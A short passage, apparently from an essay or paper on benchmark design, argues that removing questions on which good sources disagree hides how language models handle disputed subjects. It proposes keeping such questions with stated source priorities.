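Benchmark designers usually drop real questions on which good sources disagree, as Haas and colleagues did. This is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure how many settled facts a model can recall, but it removes the questions for which contradictions in the training text matter most. A model could do very well on the remaining questions and still handle disputed subjects badly. A benchmark could instead keep the disputed questions, state which sources take priority and why, and give credit for answers that describe the dispute accurately. Readers who preferred another source could then recalculate the scores.
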